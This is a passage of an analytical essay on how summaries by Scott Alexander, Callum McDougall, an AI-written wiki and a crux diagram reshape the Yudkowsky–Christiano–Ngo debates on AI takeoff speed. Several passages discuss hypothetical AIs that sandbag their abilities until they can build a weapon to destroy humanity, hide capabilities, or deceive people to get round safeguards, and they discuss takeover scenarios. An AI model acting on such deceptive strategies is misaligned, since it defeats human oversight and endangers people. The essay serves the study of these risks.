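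Alexander uses this example to explain Yudkowsky's objection to a planner that only considers hypothetical problems, but Yudkowsky's objection was simpler. If someone gave the planner the real world as its hypothetical problem, its plans would be as dangerous as an agent's, even though nothing inside it had changed and it still didn't care about anything. Alexander quotes Yudkowsky's argument at length, but then gives an example with the kind of villain that Yudkowsky had just told Ngo to stop looking for. A reader who remembers the example may think an AI is safe if it has no evil character hidden inside it.

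Alexander writes that Drexler's argument convinced him when he first read it, and that Yudkowsky's reply in the log "unconvinced" him. The reply counts more against Drexler's tools than against Ngo's position, because Ngo had conceded most of what Yudkowsky said about planners and was asking how capable a system could become before it was dangerous. Alexander admits that he could not put a probability on that from the discussion.

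One of his additions is a theory of willpower, which has nothing to do with AI. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed which parts of a cat's brain plan to catch a mouse. Yudkowsky remarked that animals have local rules that served their genes in the past, such as repeating what succeeded and searching through imagined plans. Alexander took from this the idea that when a heroin addict chooses between the drug and food for a child, the brain weighs the two plans by how much reward each kind has brought before. He calls this Yudkowsky's "implied" answer, because Yudkowsky had said only that animals, including humans, have such rules, not how a brain chooses between them.

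### A conversation assembled from eight years

Near the start of the April essay, Alexander says that the real debate is "scattered over several blog posts and chat logs" and that he will tell it "as if it all happened at once". His main sources are Yudkowsky's 2013 report on returns to cognitive reinvestment, Christiano's February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the comments Yudkowsky typed while reading that essay on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky's chat with Christiano later that evening, and readers' comments on the published log.

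The section on recursive self-improvement, for example, begins with a passage in which Yudkowsky argues with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected transistor density to keep doubling every year and a half even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asks whether researchers who think a million times faster would still need a year and a half. Alexander gives the naive answer as 0.000015 years, which is ten times too long. The correct figure is about 47 seconds. He rightly adds that other inputs would matter more at that scale.

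Then "Paul answers" with a passage from 2018, and Yudkowsky replies with a comment from 2021. These read like three turns of a conversation, but Christiano wrote his more than three years before Yudkowsky's objection, so he never gets to respond to it. The same happens in the section on chimpanzees. The order makes the arguments easier to follow, and it gives Yudkowsky the last quotation on both topics.

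Alexander also thinks self-improvement is where Yudkowsky most wants to take the discussion. In his log with Christiano, however, Yudkowsky sketches a self-improving AI and immediately warns readers not to treat that scenario as the "lynchpin" of his worldview. He offers it as one example of how an AI with 95% of the technology might have far less than 95% of the effect. He had asked for the same care in his note at the start of the first Ngo log.

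Alexander first gives a short prelude on 2008 that presents Hanson as the first gradualist and Christiano as his successor. Yudkowsky also saw a similarity, and wrote that "Takeoff Speeds" seemed to come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the foom debate. Alexander moves on to Christiano because he thinks Hanson's expectation that uploaded human brains would come first has aged badly.

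The line of descent is real, but Alexander simplifies Hanson's position to draw it. In the prelude, Hanson expects AI to be "a gradual affair" lasting decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expects it to be lightning-fast. Hanson had in fact forecast an economy that doubles in months, which would be very fast by any historical standard, but he denied that a single project would capture most of the gains. Christiano made a similar point in a 2022 exchange with Soares, saying that Hanson accepts self-improvement but expects other upheavals first, and expects the process to be less local and less fast than Yudkowsky does. Someone who knows the 2008 debate only through Alexander's prelude would think it was about speed, and would miss the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had both called central, which was whether the gains would go mostly to one project.

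### The illustrations

Alexander's illustrations are probably what most readers will remember, and some are more accurate than others.

Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that a trend can look smooth on a graph drawn afterwards and still shock the people who live through it. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. At a steady tripling, those two years begin less than two and a half years apart. Yudkowsky's own example was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical. He wrote that there is always some step in a process that is "continuous on some level". Alexander goes further in describing Yudkowsky's view of the atomic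 bomb, saying that no slightly worse bomb came first as a warning. Yudkowsky accepted that precursors exist but expected them to come too late, or do too little, to warn anyone.

Alexander also uses an example to explain how dishonest AIs could hide a smooth trend. An AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and thinks it will need 800 to build a weapon that destroys humanity, so it should pretend to be stupid for a year. In the log and in Shah's summary of it, the AI instead waits until it can hide everything it does. Yudkowsky thought the people running the AI might also hide its abilities, because a machine capable enough to alarm outsiders but not to save the world would only bring them trouble. Alexander mentions only the AI's deception.

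Alexander imagines a company without a sales department to illustrate Christiano's answer to the example of chimps and humans. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so a simple change could make them much better at both. But AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Alexander's company designs brilliant products for years and never tries to sell any. When the chief executive finally sets up a sales department, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, which could happen only because the company had been so careless about profit.

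The sales department illustration explains Christiano's argument well, but it assumes that companies know what they lack and how to get it, which Yudkowsky rejected. Every chief executive knows what a sales department is and how to hire one, but nobody in 2021 knew what, if anything, GPT-3 lacked that humans have. If the missing part has to be discovered, companies can want it badly and still go without it for years, then get it all at once. Christiano thought that the work of a large industry makes such surprises rare, but the illustration makes them look almost impossible.

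Alexander also adds his own calculation about chimps. If evolution's relevant history began 500 million years ago and AI's began in 1955, then the seven million years since humans and chimps shared a common ancestor correspond to about one year of AI research. An AI at the level of a chimp probably couldn't double world output, so going from chimp level to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. He calls the comparison "forced". Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison using the 10,000 years in which people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI. He put the equivalent at a month, or possibly an hour. On Alexander's scale, it would be about twelve hours.

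Alexander ends up persuaded by Christiano not to give the chimp example much weight. He adds that someone who wants to avoid analogies, as Yudkowsky did in 2013, shouldn't keep coming back to this one. The complaint is fair only if the example is an analogy. In the paragraphs directly after those Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky treats humans as evidence about which minds are possible, without claiming that AI history will repeat human history. He argues that evolution adds genes slowly and only a few at a time, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities over chimps all at once. He infers that some small change to a chimp-like mind must produce a much more general one, whatever evolution was selecting for.

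This argument answers the complaint about analogies, but Alexander's readers don't see it. It doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change suddenly, or before less general systems have transformed the economy, so Christiano could accept it and still expect a slow takeoff.

### The reactor argument

Christiano argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't behave like this, and compared self-improvement with a nuclear reactor. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. Yudkowsky pointed to the "very huge gap in output behavior" between a factor of 0.999 and a factor of 1.001.

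If the reaction starts with one neutron and the factor is k, generation n contains kⁿ neutrons on average.

| Generation | Neutrons at k = 0.999 | Neutrons at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | About 22,000 |

When k is less than 1, the total over all generations is 1/(1 − k), so a factor of 0.999 produces 1,000 neutrons before the reaction dies out. With a factor of 1.001, which is 0.2% higher, the total has passed 21 million by generation 10,000 and is still rising.

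The top row of the table shows that after 100 generations, an observer could barely tell the two reactions apart. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double. For AI improvements, 693 generations would take 29 days if each took an hour, or about 58 years if each took a month. Yudkowsky's comparison explains how a tiny difference in ability could decide whether self-improvement dies out or runs away, but it doesn't show that the runaway would be quick. A quick runaway would require very short generations or a factor that soon rises well above 1.

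Alexander says the comparison confused him, and he sets it aside because there is "no equivalent of neutron decay". He argues that any AI that can consistently improve its intelligence is already critical in some sense. This would be right if neutrons stood for intelligence, since an AI doesn't usually lose abilities it has gained. But the neutrons can also stand for improvements. Suppose each improvement helps an AI find another that is 0.999 times as large. The AI gets better at every step, but its total gains never exceed 1,000 times the first, so it is still below the critical threshold. Alexander had just quoted Christiano's description of systems like this, which "fizzle out" after generating a few improvements.

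Alexander replaces the reactor with Elon Musk, who swaps his brain for a computer of equal ability and spends eternity trying to improve it. If the first breakthrough takes a year and adds one IQ point, the next might take longer, because Musk has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Alexander says that predicting an intelligence explosion means assuming the gain in intelligence outweighs the added difficulty.

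This version has a threshold too. If each breakthrough takes 0.999 times as long as the one before, Musk can make any number of them in under 1,000 years. The waits grow forever if each takes 1.001 times as long. But this close to the threshold, the difference takes a long time to show. After a century, Musk would have made about 105 breakthroughs in the first case and 95 in the second.

Alexander therefore keeps the two competing effects but drops the point of Yudkowsky's threshold, which is that a slightly worse self-improver can have much smaller effects. The factor can rise smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, with no jump in the technology, and still change the eventual output enormously. A few paragraphs later, Alexander objects that Yudkowsky "has to assume this terrain is full of gaps", with AIs that help a little, then nothing useful for a long way, then superintelligence. He says such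 a specific prediction needs evidence, and he doesn't see any. The objection works against the claim that intermediate AIs will be useless, which Yudkowsky also came close to making, but not against the reactor argument, which doesn't depend on gaps.

A better answer is that the reaction is already running. Alexander gets close to this when he reads Christiano as saying that "the loop" has begun with Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and with economic progress in general. If people and their machines together already have a factor above 1, nothing special happens when the machines could keep improving without people. Progress gets faster as the machines do more of the work. Christiano said nearly this in his exchange with Soares. He expected increasing returns well before takeoff, with AI progress slow at first compared with human abilities but accelerating. Yudkowsky would then have to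 show that the machines' own loop soon becomes far faster than the shared one, which he can't do with the reactor comparison.

### What Alexander imagined for each side

At this point Alexander asks what Christiano would say and writes a reply for him. The reply is that AI research uses both human and AI work, and as the AI gets better, each breakthrough needs less human time. A breakthrough will need 0.001 hours of human time before it needs none, so the last step to full automation won't make much difference.

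Christiano had already replied on the evening of 14 September. He asked Yudkowsky to consider the point at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether the "entire field" had to speed up, including the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant total output, after all practical delays. He said that if human gatekeepers came to cause most of the delay, the doubling would never happen and he would have been wrong. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing.

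Alexander's invented version keeps the gradual replacement of human work. It leaves out how long each doubling takes, what would prove Christiano wrong, and Christiano's concession about delayed adoption. The concession matters because Alexander classes regulation among the merely "contingent" disagreements, while Christiano says a long delay in adoption could produce the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.

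Alexander then suggests two answers Yudkowsky could give and rejects both. The first is that any AI able to do two-thirds of the work in groundbreaking AI research could do all of it. Alexander doubts this because he thinks that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. Alexander wrote this answer himself. When Christiano put the actual argument to Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied mainly with questions about bottlenecks and said that he lived in "a mental world full of weird prototypes". The second answer, that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days, is close to what Yudkowsky had written.

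Alexander is open about most of these changes. He marks his guesses with phrases such as "I think he'd say", which makes his essays safer to quote than Sotala's chapter, which has unmarked quotations. His illustrations are easier to misattribute because they usually appear between two real quotations.

| Passage | What it is |
|---|---|
| A window of three months to two years in which few groups have AGI | Quotation from Yudkowsky |
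| Tool AI against agent AI | Alexander's frame for Ngo, credited partly to Drexler |
| An infinitely good GPT writes a paper on alignment | Imagined for Ngo |
| Regulation and deception could hide a smooth trend | Paraphrase of Yudkowsky |
| An AI whose IQ triples every year | Alexander's illustration of Yudkowsky's view |
| A company with no sales department | Alexander's illustration of Christiano's view |
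| Human and AI work combine to produce research | Imagined for Christiano, who had made a related argument |
| No AI could do two-thirds of the research | Imagined for Yudkowsky, then rejected |
| The chimp example deserves little weight | Alexander's judgement |

Alexander's paraphrase is weakest on the parts that interest him least. He finds the direct chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano disappointing and says both were on their best behaviour, meaning that they were boring. But Yudkowsky had ended his written comments that evening by saying he had no energy left for calm arguments, only "despair that can be given voice", and in the chat Christiano wondered aloud whether he was being annoying on purpose.

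In the chat, Christiano predicted that companies would spend trillions on AI research and development before the end. Alexander says that Yudkowsky was "mildly skeptical" of this and that it doesn't seem to be the crux. But Yudkowsky had said that it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and Christiano had said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The two had great trouble finding a prediction they disagreed about, and Alexander passed over this one. He does report their later bet on the Mathematical Olympiad.

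### Replies from the participants

After calling Christiano the new holder of the gradualist torch, Alexander adds in brackets that he had not realised until they talked that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. This important correction fits poorly with the rest of the essay, which presents Christiano and Yudkowsky as defending opposite forecasts, though Alexander does call the torch "a relative position".

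For the first essay, Alexander asked Yudkowsky how likely the dangers in the Ngo debate were. The arguments had persuaded Alexander that an AI built to answer questions could become an agent, but he couldn't tell whether the chance was 50% or 99%. Yudkowsky replied with a general rule for discounting plans. He said that if a strict pessimist thinks a plan is 99% likely to work, it has perhaps a 50% chance in real life, and if an optimist gives a plan 60%, its real chance is below 1%. This shows how much Yudkowsky distrusts other people's estimates, but it isn't an estimate for question-answering AI.

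Alexander and Yudkowsky also talked directly in a chatroom, as a follow-up to the MIRI conversations. Alexander brought a list of questions, and they discussed how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and when AI systems show consequentialism. Two months after the first essay, Ngo talked about his debate with Yudkowsky in Filan's (2022) podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*.

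The April essay has a section on comments, where Yudkowsky and Christiano answer each other and other readers of the log. Matthew Barnett had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that one can't tell from perplexity when a model will become useful. Yudkowsky took this up and asked what it could mean to be a gradualist about abilities that have no known relation to the smooth trends. Christiano called the point "totally bogus" and said he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any current benchmark, and that Yudkowsky was free to propose another measure.

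Alexander suggests that Christiano was making "a kind of argument from incredulity", meaning that Christiano couldn't believe AI would have no effects that anyone could trace gradually. But Christiano was mostly asking for a measure that would give different answers under the two views. He had also asked for one in the chat, and it was a reasonable request to make of someone who said that gradualists kept being surprised.

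### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

Alexander supports this verdict with evidence about other people's opinions, although it looks like his own judgement of who was right because it comes after several thousand words of argument, under the heading "And The Winner Is…". Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still thought Christiano's version of a slow takeoff more likely than not, but had moved slightly towards Yudkowsky after the debate. Readers in an informal survey had moved the same way. "Absolutely" refers to where opinion stood and "directionally" to which way it had shifted.

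Even as a report on opinion, the verdict fits only half of the evidence. The survey's median ended on Yudkowsky's side of the midpoint, which supports the second part of the verdict but contradicts the first. The forecasters gave a slow takeoff a probability very close to Christiano's own two in three, so they could agree with him almost exactly and still think Yudkowsky had a good chance of being right.

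Readers have to piece together Alexander's own opinion from earlier in the essay. He discounts the chimp example, thinks AI can do part of a researcher's job before it can do all of it, and wants more evidence before he believes in a sudden jump in capability. All three views favor Christiano, although the last depends partly on Alexander setting the reactor argument aside.

His practical advice is more cautious than the verdict. Early in the essay, he says that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about having every technical detail ready in advance and more about steering governments and companies. He closes by quoting a commenter, Raemon, who thinks a slow takeoff may be more frightening than a fast one, because the world would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and poorly understood but unintelligent systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence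 could. Alexander concludes that people should prepare for both slow and fast takeoffs.

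## What happens when a summary is built on another summary?

Callum McDougall found *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* "incredibly clear and informative" and wanted to do the same for another part of the MIRI conversations. In spring 2022 he entered a contest run by the university group EA Berkeley, which offered prizes of up to $2,500 and received 48 entries from 26 universities. Entrants had to explain a piece of research more clearly and supply a new example or application, which may be why he brought in so much from outside the log.

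He chose the conversation in which nine people followed up the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky in September and October 2021. He first sets out the two men's positions and tells readers that he is following Alexander's description of them. That part of his text is a summary of a summary, while the rest comes mostly from the log.

### Claims that passed through Alexander

| Subject | The participants | Alexander | McDougall |
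|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a fast takeoff | Yudkowsky: two years would serve his argument as well as a week | A few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point | "maybe even a few hours" |
| Chimps and humans | Christiano doubts that the example shows much about AI; Yudkowsky replies | Quotes both, with Yudkowsky last | Gives Christiano's answer without the reply |
| Self-improvement | Yudkowsky: a feedback loop behaves very differently on either side of a threshold | Quotes this, finds it confusing and substitutes his own example | Leaves out the threshold |

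The first row makes Yudkowsky easier to refute. Someone who knows only McDougall's version might count a year-long takeoff as evidence against him, even though it would fit what he said in 2008 and what Alexander reported.

In the second row, Christiano now has the last word in both exchanges, because McDougall had less space and cut Yudkowsky's replies on chimps and self-improvement. McDougall also quotes Alexander's invented example of a company with no sales department, with proper credit, and calls it "exactly what, according to Paul's view, we shouldn't expect". Alexander's example has thus become the main statement of what Christiano thinks.

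McDougall also simplifies Alexander's advice, recommending technical research for a fast takeoff and mainly governance for a slow one, and leaving out Alexander's recommendation to prepare for both. Christiano doesn't fit this division well, since he expected a slow takeoff but worked on technical alignment.

In the comments, one reader objected to the missing threshold, saying that Yudkowsky did not expect an explosion as soon as AI gave any help with research. If the AI makes research 10% better, the reader wrote, an intelligence of 10 becomes 11, then about 11.1, then about 11.11, and never explodes. If it makes research 100% better, 10 becomes 20, then 40, then 80. A second commenter asked what functions the reader had in mind, since a repeated 10% gain should give 11, 12.1 and 13.31, which also grows without limit. The reader replied, "Yep, I'm wrong", and explained that they had been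 thinking of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2.

The reader had mixed two rules. The first set of numbers is correct if each improvement leads to another one a tenth as large. The gains are then 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, so intelligence never reaches 11.12. In the second set, the gains compound. The correction was right about the arithmetic, but the reader's main point, that self-improvement can either die out or run away, was closer to Yudkowsky's argument than the distillation was. McDougall agreed that Yudkowsky was not predicting an explosion from slight help, and pointed to "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" for the actual models. He had not read that report in detail and passed on a general impression of it, including the view that it relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement.

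Christiano answered the threshold model himself in a comment under the log that McDougall was summarising. He wrote that he didn't really buy it, though he had never seen the justification. He argued that if a model slightly smarter than you would foom in 20 years, you could make yourself slightly smarter and would probably foom in about 20 years too. On this view, a small difference in ability makes a small difference in timing. This answers Yudkowsky more directly than anything in Alexander or McDougall.

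### Jumps in the history of technology

McDougall divides the log into three subjects, and admits the division is a little artificial. The first is whether we can learn anything about AI from past technologies. Bensinger argued in the log that physics "doesn't care" about human ideas of impact. The power of the first nuclear bomb depended on nuclear physics, so someone trying to predict it should have spent little or no time on the history of steam engines and telescopes.

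McDougall tested the gradualist view against AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies that the group updated until 2020. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend.

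McDougall correctly reports that ten events produced large, robust discontinuities in the 38 trends studied, but readers may divide ten by 38 and conclude that 26% of the trends had such a jump. One event can affect several trends, and 12 of the 38, or 32%, had at least one. McDougall also passes on the more important warning that the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats its figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

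McDougall offers two explanations for the jumps. Some occur in measures that have little to do with what people want. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells to a height of about 42 kilometres, nearly six times the previous record, but did little for the German war effort. Others occur when a technology first becomes good enough for a task. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was far faster than any ship, and AI Impacts counts it as 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. McDougall points out that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, it would have been barely faster than the ships, so there would have been no jump. This is probably his best addition, because it shows how gradual improvement in one measure can produce a sudden change in another, as Yudkowsky had been arguing all along. McDougall dates the flight to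 1909, but it took place in 1919.

McDougall leaves out nuclear weapons, the case most relevant to the log, where Bensinger and Shah had argued about them at length. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but found no clear improvement in their cost-effectiveness. For the other side, McDougall mentions that AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, did not count as a jump, but he could have added that the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

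### From 24% to 5%

The log's participants repeatedly mentioned a 5% figure for large discontinuities. Nuño Sempere commented that his own estimate was much higher. His *a prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which he assessed mostly by reading their entries. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a rate of 24%.

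McDougall repeats the 24% but not the lower end of the estimate. Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 cases would meet AI Impacts' standard, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. A commenter from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found that the group had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five would meet the standard, or 10%. Sempere also separately estimated about a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity in AI, though he said he had not reached that figure in a principled way.

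Shah's 5% began as a supposition. He asked Bensinger to imagine that one technology in 20 had made a sudden large impact, and said he would start from about the same figure for AI because he saw no particular detail that should change it much. After Sempere's comment, he accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but gave four reasons for a lower figure here:

1. The jump has to come at a particular point, when AI reaches roughly human level.
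2. People have worked on AI for 60 years, so they have probably found many of the easy improvements.
3. Nobody can point to anything in AI that should cause a jump, as new physics did for nuclear weapons.
4. The jump in question is enormous, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth.

Shah concluded that these reasons would push his estimate "way lower than 5%", leaving aside the chance that his whole model was wrong. McDougall gives the first three reasons and writes that they lower the estimate to "maybe even as low as 5%". He thus presents 5%, a figure Shah thought too high, as the lowest Shah would consider.

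Leaving out the fourth reason changes what Shah's 5% refers to. Shah gave a higher probability to smaller jumps, such as a fast takeoff by Christiano's doubling test. A reader of McDougall could compare Shah's 5% with Christiano's one in three and think the two disagreed sharply, although they were answering different questions. McDougall makes a similar slip in a footnote, citing Christiano's figure as evidence of what Christiano thinks about AGI "coming from nowhere in 3 years", although a takeoff can be fast by the doubling test without coming from nowhere.

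The distillation also omits the clearest statements of the disagreement over base rates. Bensinger compared using the record of all technologies to entering a bookshop and worrying that it has no books because most shops don't sell them. Shah imagined a random sentence generator producing the claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Shah thought we should give this less than a 10% chance if we know nothing about Alice, and raise the figure if we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Bensinger thought we already knew from the human example what kind of shop we were in, while Shah thought we had learned nothing comparable about Alice.

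McDougall gets one of Bensinger's answers wrong. Ngo had suggested that history might show that people are biased, for instance towards exaggerating how much new technologies differ from old ones. In McDougall's version, Bensinger replies that such a bias is unlikely to exist. In the log, Bensinger wonders whether people overestimate prototypes, answers "Probably, I guess?", and doubts only that the bias is strong enough to matter.

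### Startups and successors

The second subject is Thiel's idea that valuable secrets remain to be found. McDougall explains it by quoting Alexander's review of Thiel's book *Zero to One*, so readers again get Thiel's idea through Alexander. Christiano had not read much Thiel either. He said he just had a "vibe" of what the term meant, then stated his own beliefs that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work and that more people do that work when the rewards are larger.

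McDougall reports both beliefs accurately but leaves out Yudkowsky's reply, in which he agreed that inventions take work. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's conclusion also required that AGI take something like $100 billion, that several parties invest $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion already bring large benefits. He also thought that core research teams often don't scale well past 50 people. The two disagreed about whether partial effort brings partial results, but without this reply they seem to disagree about whether inventions take effort.

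McDougall adds Elon Musk, Steve Jobs and Thiel as people who succeeded too often for it to be luck, and calls this evidence anecdotal. He also reports a counterpoint from Karnofsky, who remarked that Thiel's most ambitious investments in physical technology had not come close to their goals. Karnofsky's broader argument was that if he gave more than a 5% chance to the kind of jump Yudkowsky described, he did not see how to avoid giving as high a chance to countless startups with equally plausible stories about transforming their industries.

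The third subject is human ability. Yudkowsky said that Jobs had looked for someone 90% as good as himself to run Apple and failed, even though he could offer almost unlimited money. Yudkowsky had hoped that his own writings would produce people who could replace him, and thought this had largely failed too. He proposed a "Sparse World Hypothesis", which holds that exceptional people have few near-equals because they have to pass many thresholds at once before their skills begin to compound. He thought a gradualist should have expected the opposite, since humans are built so alike. When Ngo asked for a source on Jobs, Yudkowsky said it was his memory of a conversation with the grantmaker Nick Beckstead. McDougall writes "According to this account" without mentioning how indirect the account was.

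He gives Christiano's reply, that differences between people are a poor guide to progress in AI, but leaves out Shulman's more specific one. Shulman argued that ordinary statistics already predict few people at the extremes. Few people are near the top on several traits at once, and large companies and winner-take-all markets magnify small advantages. If one person in a thousand has each of three unrelated traits, one in a billion has all three, or about eight people on Earth. On this explanation, the failure to replace Jobs is very weak evidence about thresholds in AI.

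After this, Christiano proposed a question closer to the core of his dispute with Yudkowsky, whether GPT-3 would foom after five person-years of engineering, although McDougall writes that their conversation "doesn't go much further". Yudkowsky could not tell which side each of them was supposed to take. Christiano answered that it would, but much more slowly than humans had. He later explained in a comment that he was imagining perfectly reliable hardware and possibly billions of years. Ngo had called the claim "really wild", and it shows how far Christiano was willing to treat the difference between GPT-3 and humans as one of degree.

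### The label "catastrophist"

McDougall calls the two sides gradualists and catastrophists. The second term comes from Tallinn, who used it in a one-paragraph summary of the debate in the log on 28 September. Yudkowsky did not adopt it there. He described Hanson as "more gradualist than I was", which puts both men on the same scale. Alexander's essay uses the terms fast and slow takeoff.

Tallinn and McDougall use "catastrophist" for someone who expects a sudden change, as geologists once used it for those who thought sudden upheavals had shaped the Earth. Most readers will take it to mean someone who expects a disaster. Yudkowsky expected both, so the label fits him in either sense. But it makes gradualists sound reassuring, and Christiano had rejected the inference that gradual change is safe.

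### Summaries written by machines

An AI-generated abstract of *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in an online bibliography conflates the same two ideas, describing the essay as a comparison of a "sudden and catastrophic" takeoff with a gradual one. It also refers to "the authors", although the essay has only one.

Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* covers Yudkowsky's debates with Hanson, Ngo, Christiano and others, and marks his predictions as right, wrong or pending. Language models write the whole wiki, mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its creator calls it an experiment and warns that a percentage or grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess.

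According to the wiki page, Yudkowsky's most significant correct prediction was that simple AI architectures would generalise across many domains. This contradicts a quotation just below it, in which Yudkowsky says that systems like GPT-3 were simpler and generalised more than the complex architectures he had defended against Hanson. He was claiming that events had gone further in his direction than he expected, but the page presents this as a forecast he had made. Its account of Hanson's position, that AI would need many specialised systems, closely follows Yudkowsky's later description of it. Hanson's own argument in 2008 was about how much accumulated content a mind needs and how widely its builders would share it.

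The page also attributes to Yudkowsky a 2008 claim that a machine in a basement could take over the world "over a weekend". That timescale matches Hanson's 2013 restatement, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed two years in 2008.

A reader can spot a third error without opening any source. Longterm Wiki quotes the same 20-word criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence twice, attributing it once to Christiano and once to Ngo. At least one attribution is almost certainly wrong. The page also cites a podcast for Yudkowsky's estimate of a 99% or higher chance of doom, although another of its tables shows that he refused to give percentages there. It lists GPT-5 as unreleased but discusses a book published the month after GPT-5's release.

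McDougall's mistakes are easier to trace than these, because he names Alexander as his source and quotes the log at length. But the wiki cites the entire 2008 debate for the claim about simple architectures.

The wiki is more accurate than Alexander on one point. Alexander wrote that the Mathematical Olympiad bet was about whether AI would win "before 2025", while the wiki gives the deadline as the end of 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level during 2025, so a reader relying on Alexander's date would think they had missed the deadline.

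## Can the disagreements be reduced to a diagram or a numbered list?

Sotala, Alexander and McDougall each had to put the arguments in some order, and the order affected which side seemed to be winning. A crux map joins claims with lines instead of putting them in order, so a reader can see which claims support which, and where two people who mostly agree give different answers. But it leaves out almost everything else in a transcript, including the wording of the claims, how confident people were, and who was answering whom. A numbered list keeps the wording and usually shows who made each point, but readers have to work out how the points connect.

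The two main diagrams map the wider argument about AI risk, not a single transcript. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew the first in 2019, two years before the MIRI conversations. A larger team then built on it in the Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

By 2019 many people had set out arguments for AI risk, but Cottier and Shah thought few had explained why someone would favor one argument over another. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, they collected claims from recent discussions that seemed to determine which arguments a person favors, and turned them into fifteen questions. Each question has a box in the diagram and a note that explains it. The notes often include further reading and Cottier and Shah's own comments. They left out some premises they considered important but uncontroversial among safety researchers, such as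 the claim that human values are complex.

Arrows lead from a question to other questions, or to the scenarios and research approaches that an answer favors. Some arrows are labeled "yes", "no" or "defer". "Defer" is for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. An arrow means that one claim is evidence for another, but not proof. Cottier and Shah wrote reasons beside some of the arrows and warned readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagreed with its reason.

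One path begins at "Agentive AGI?", the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals without limit. Someone who answers yes has more reason to say yes to "Inconspicuous failure?", the question of whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate, because a goal-directed system might deceive people and get round every safeguard they had thought of. Answering yes to the second question supports research that aims for near proof-level assurance that an AI is aligned before anyone runs it. Someone who answers no to the first question, perhaps because they expect a broad collection of AI services like the one Drexler described, can more easily hope to correct mistakes along the way.

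Cottier and Shah associate the belief in inconspicuous failure mostly with MIRI, and Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo follows much the same path through their diagram. But like Alexander's essay, the diagram has trouble representing Ngo's position, because he treated agency as a matter of degree and the boxes allow only yes-or-no answers.

The question in the corrigibility box is whether corrigible AI has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an AI which tries to help its overseer will tend to correct small errors in its own alignment. Shah and Yudkowsky found in 2021 that they had been using "corrigibility" differently, so two people could both answer yes to Shah's own question and believe different things. The note for the box does say that the definition is vague.

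Readers also had trouble with the arrows. One asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to a scenario in which humans are economically outcompeted, since the explanation seemed to belong to a different scenario. Another suggested moving some boxes to make them easier to find, but was told that this would clutter the arrows. A third noticed that the questions were all technical and left out deliberate misuse of AI and its effects on other dangers, such as nuclear war. This commenter thought the limit sensible for a diagram about alignment, but it also means the diagram has no box for the dispute over values that fills most of Yudkowsky's closing post of 2008.

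### From a drawing to a model

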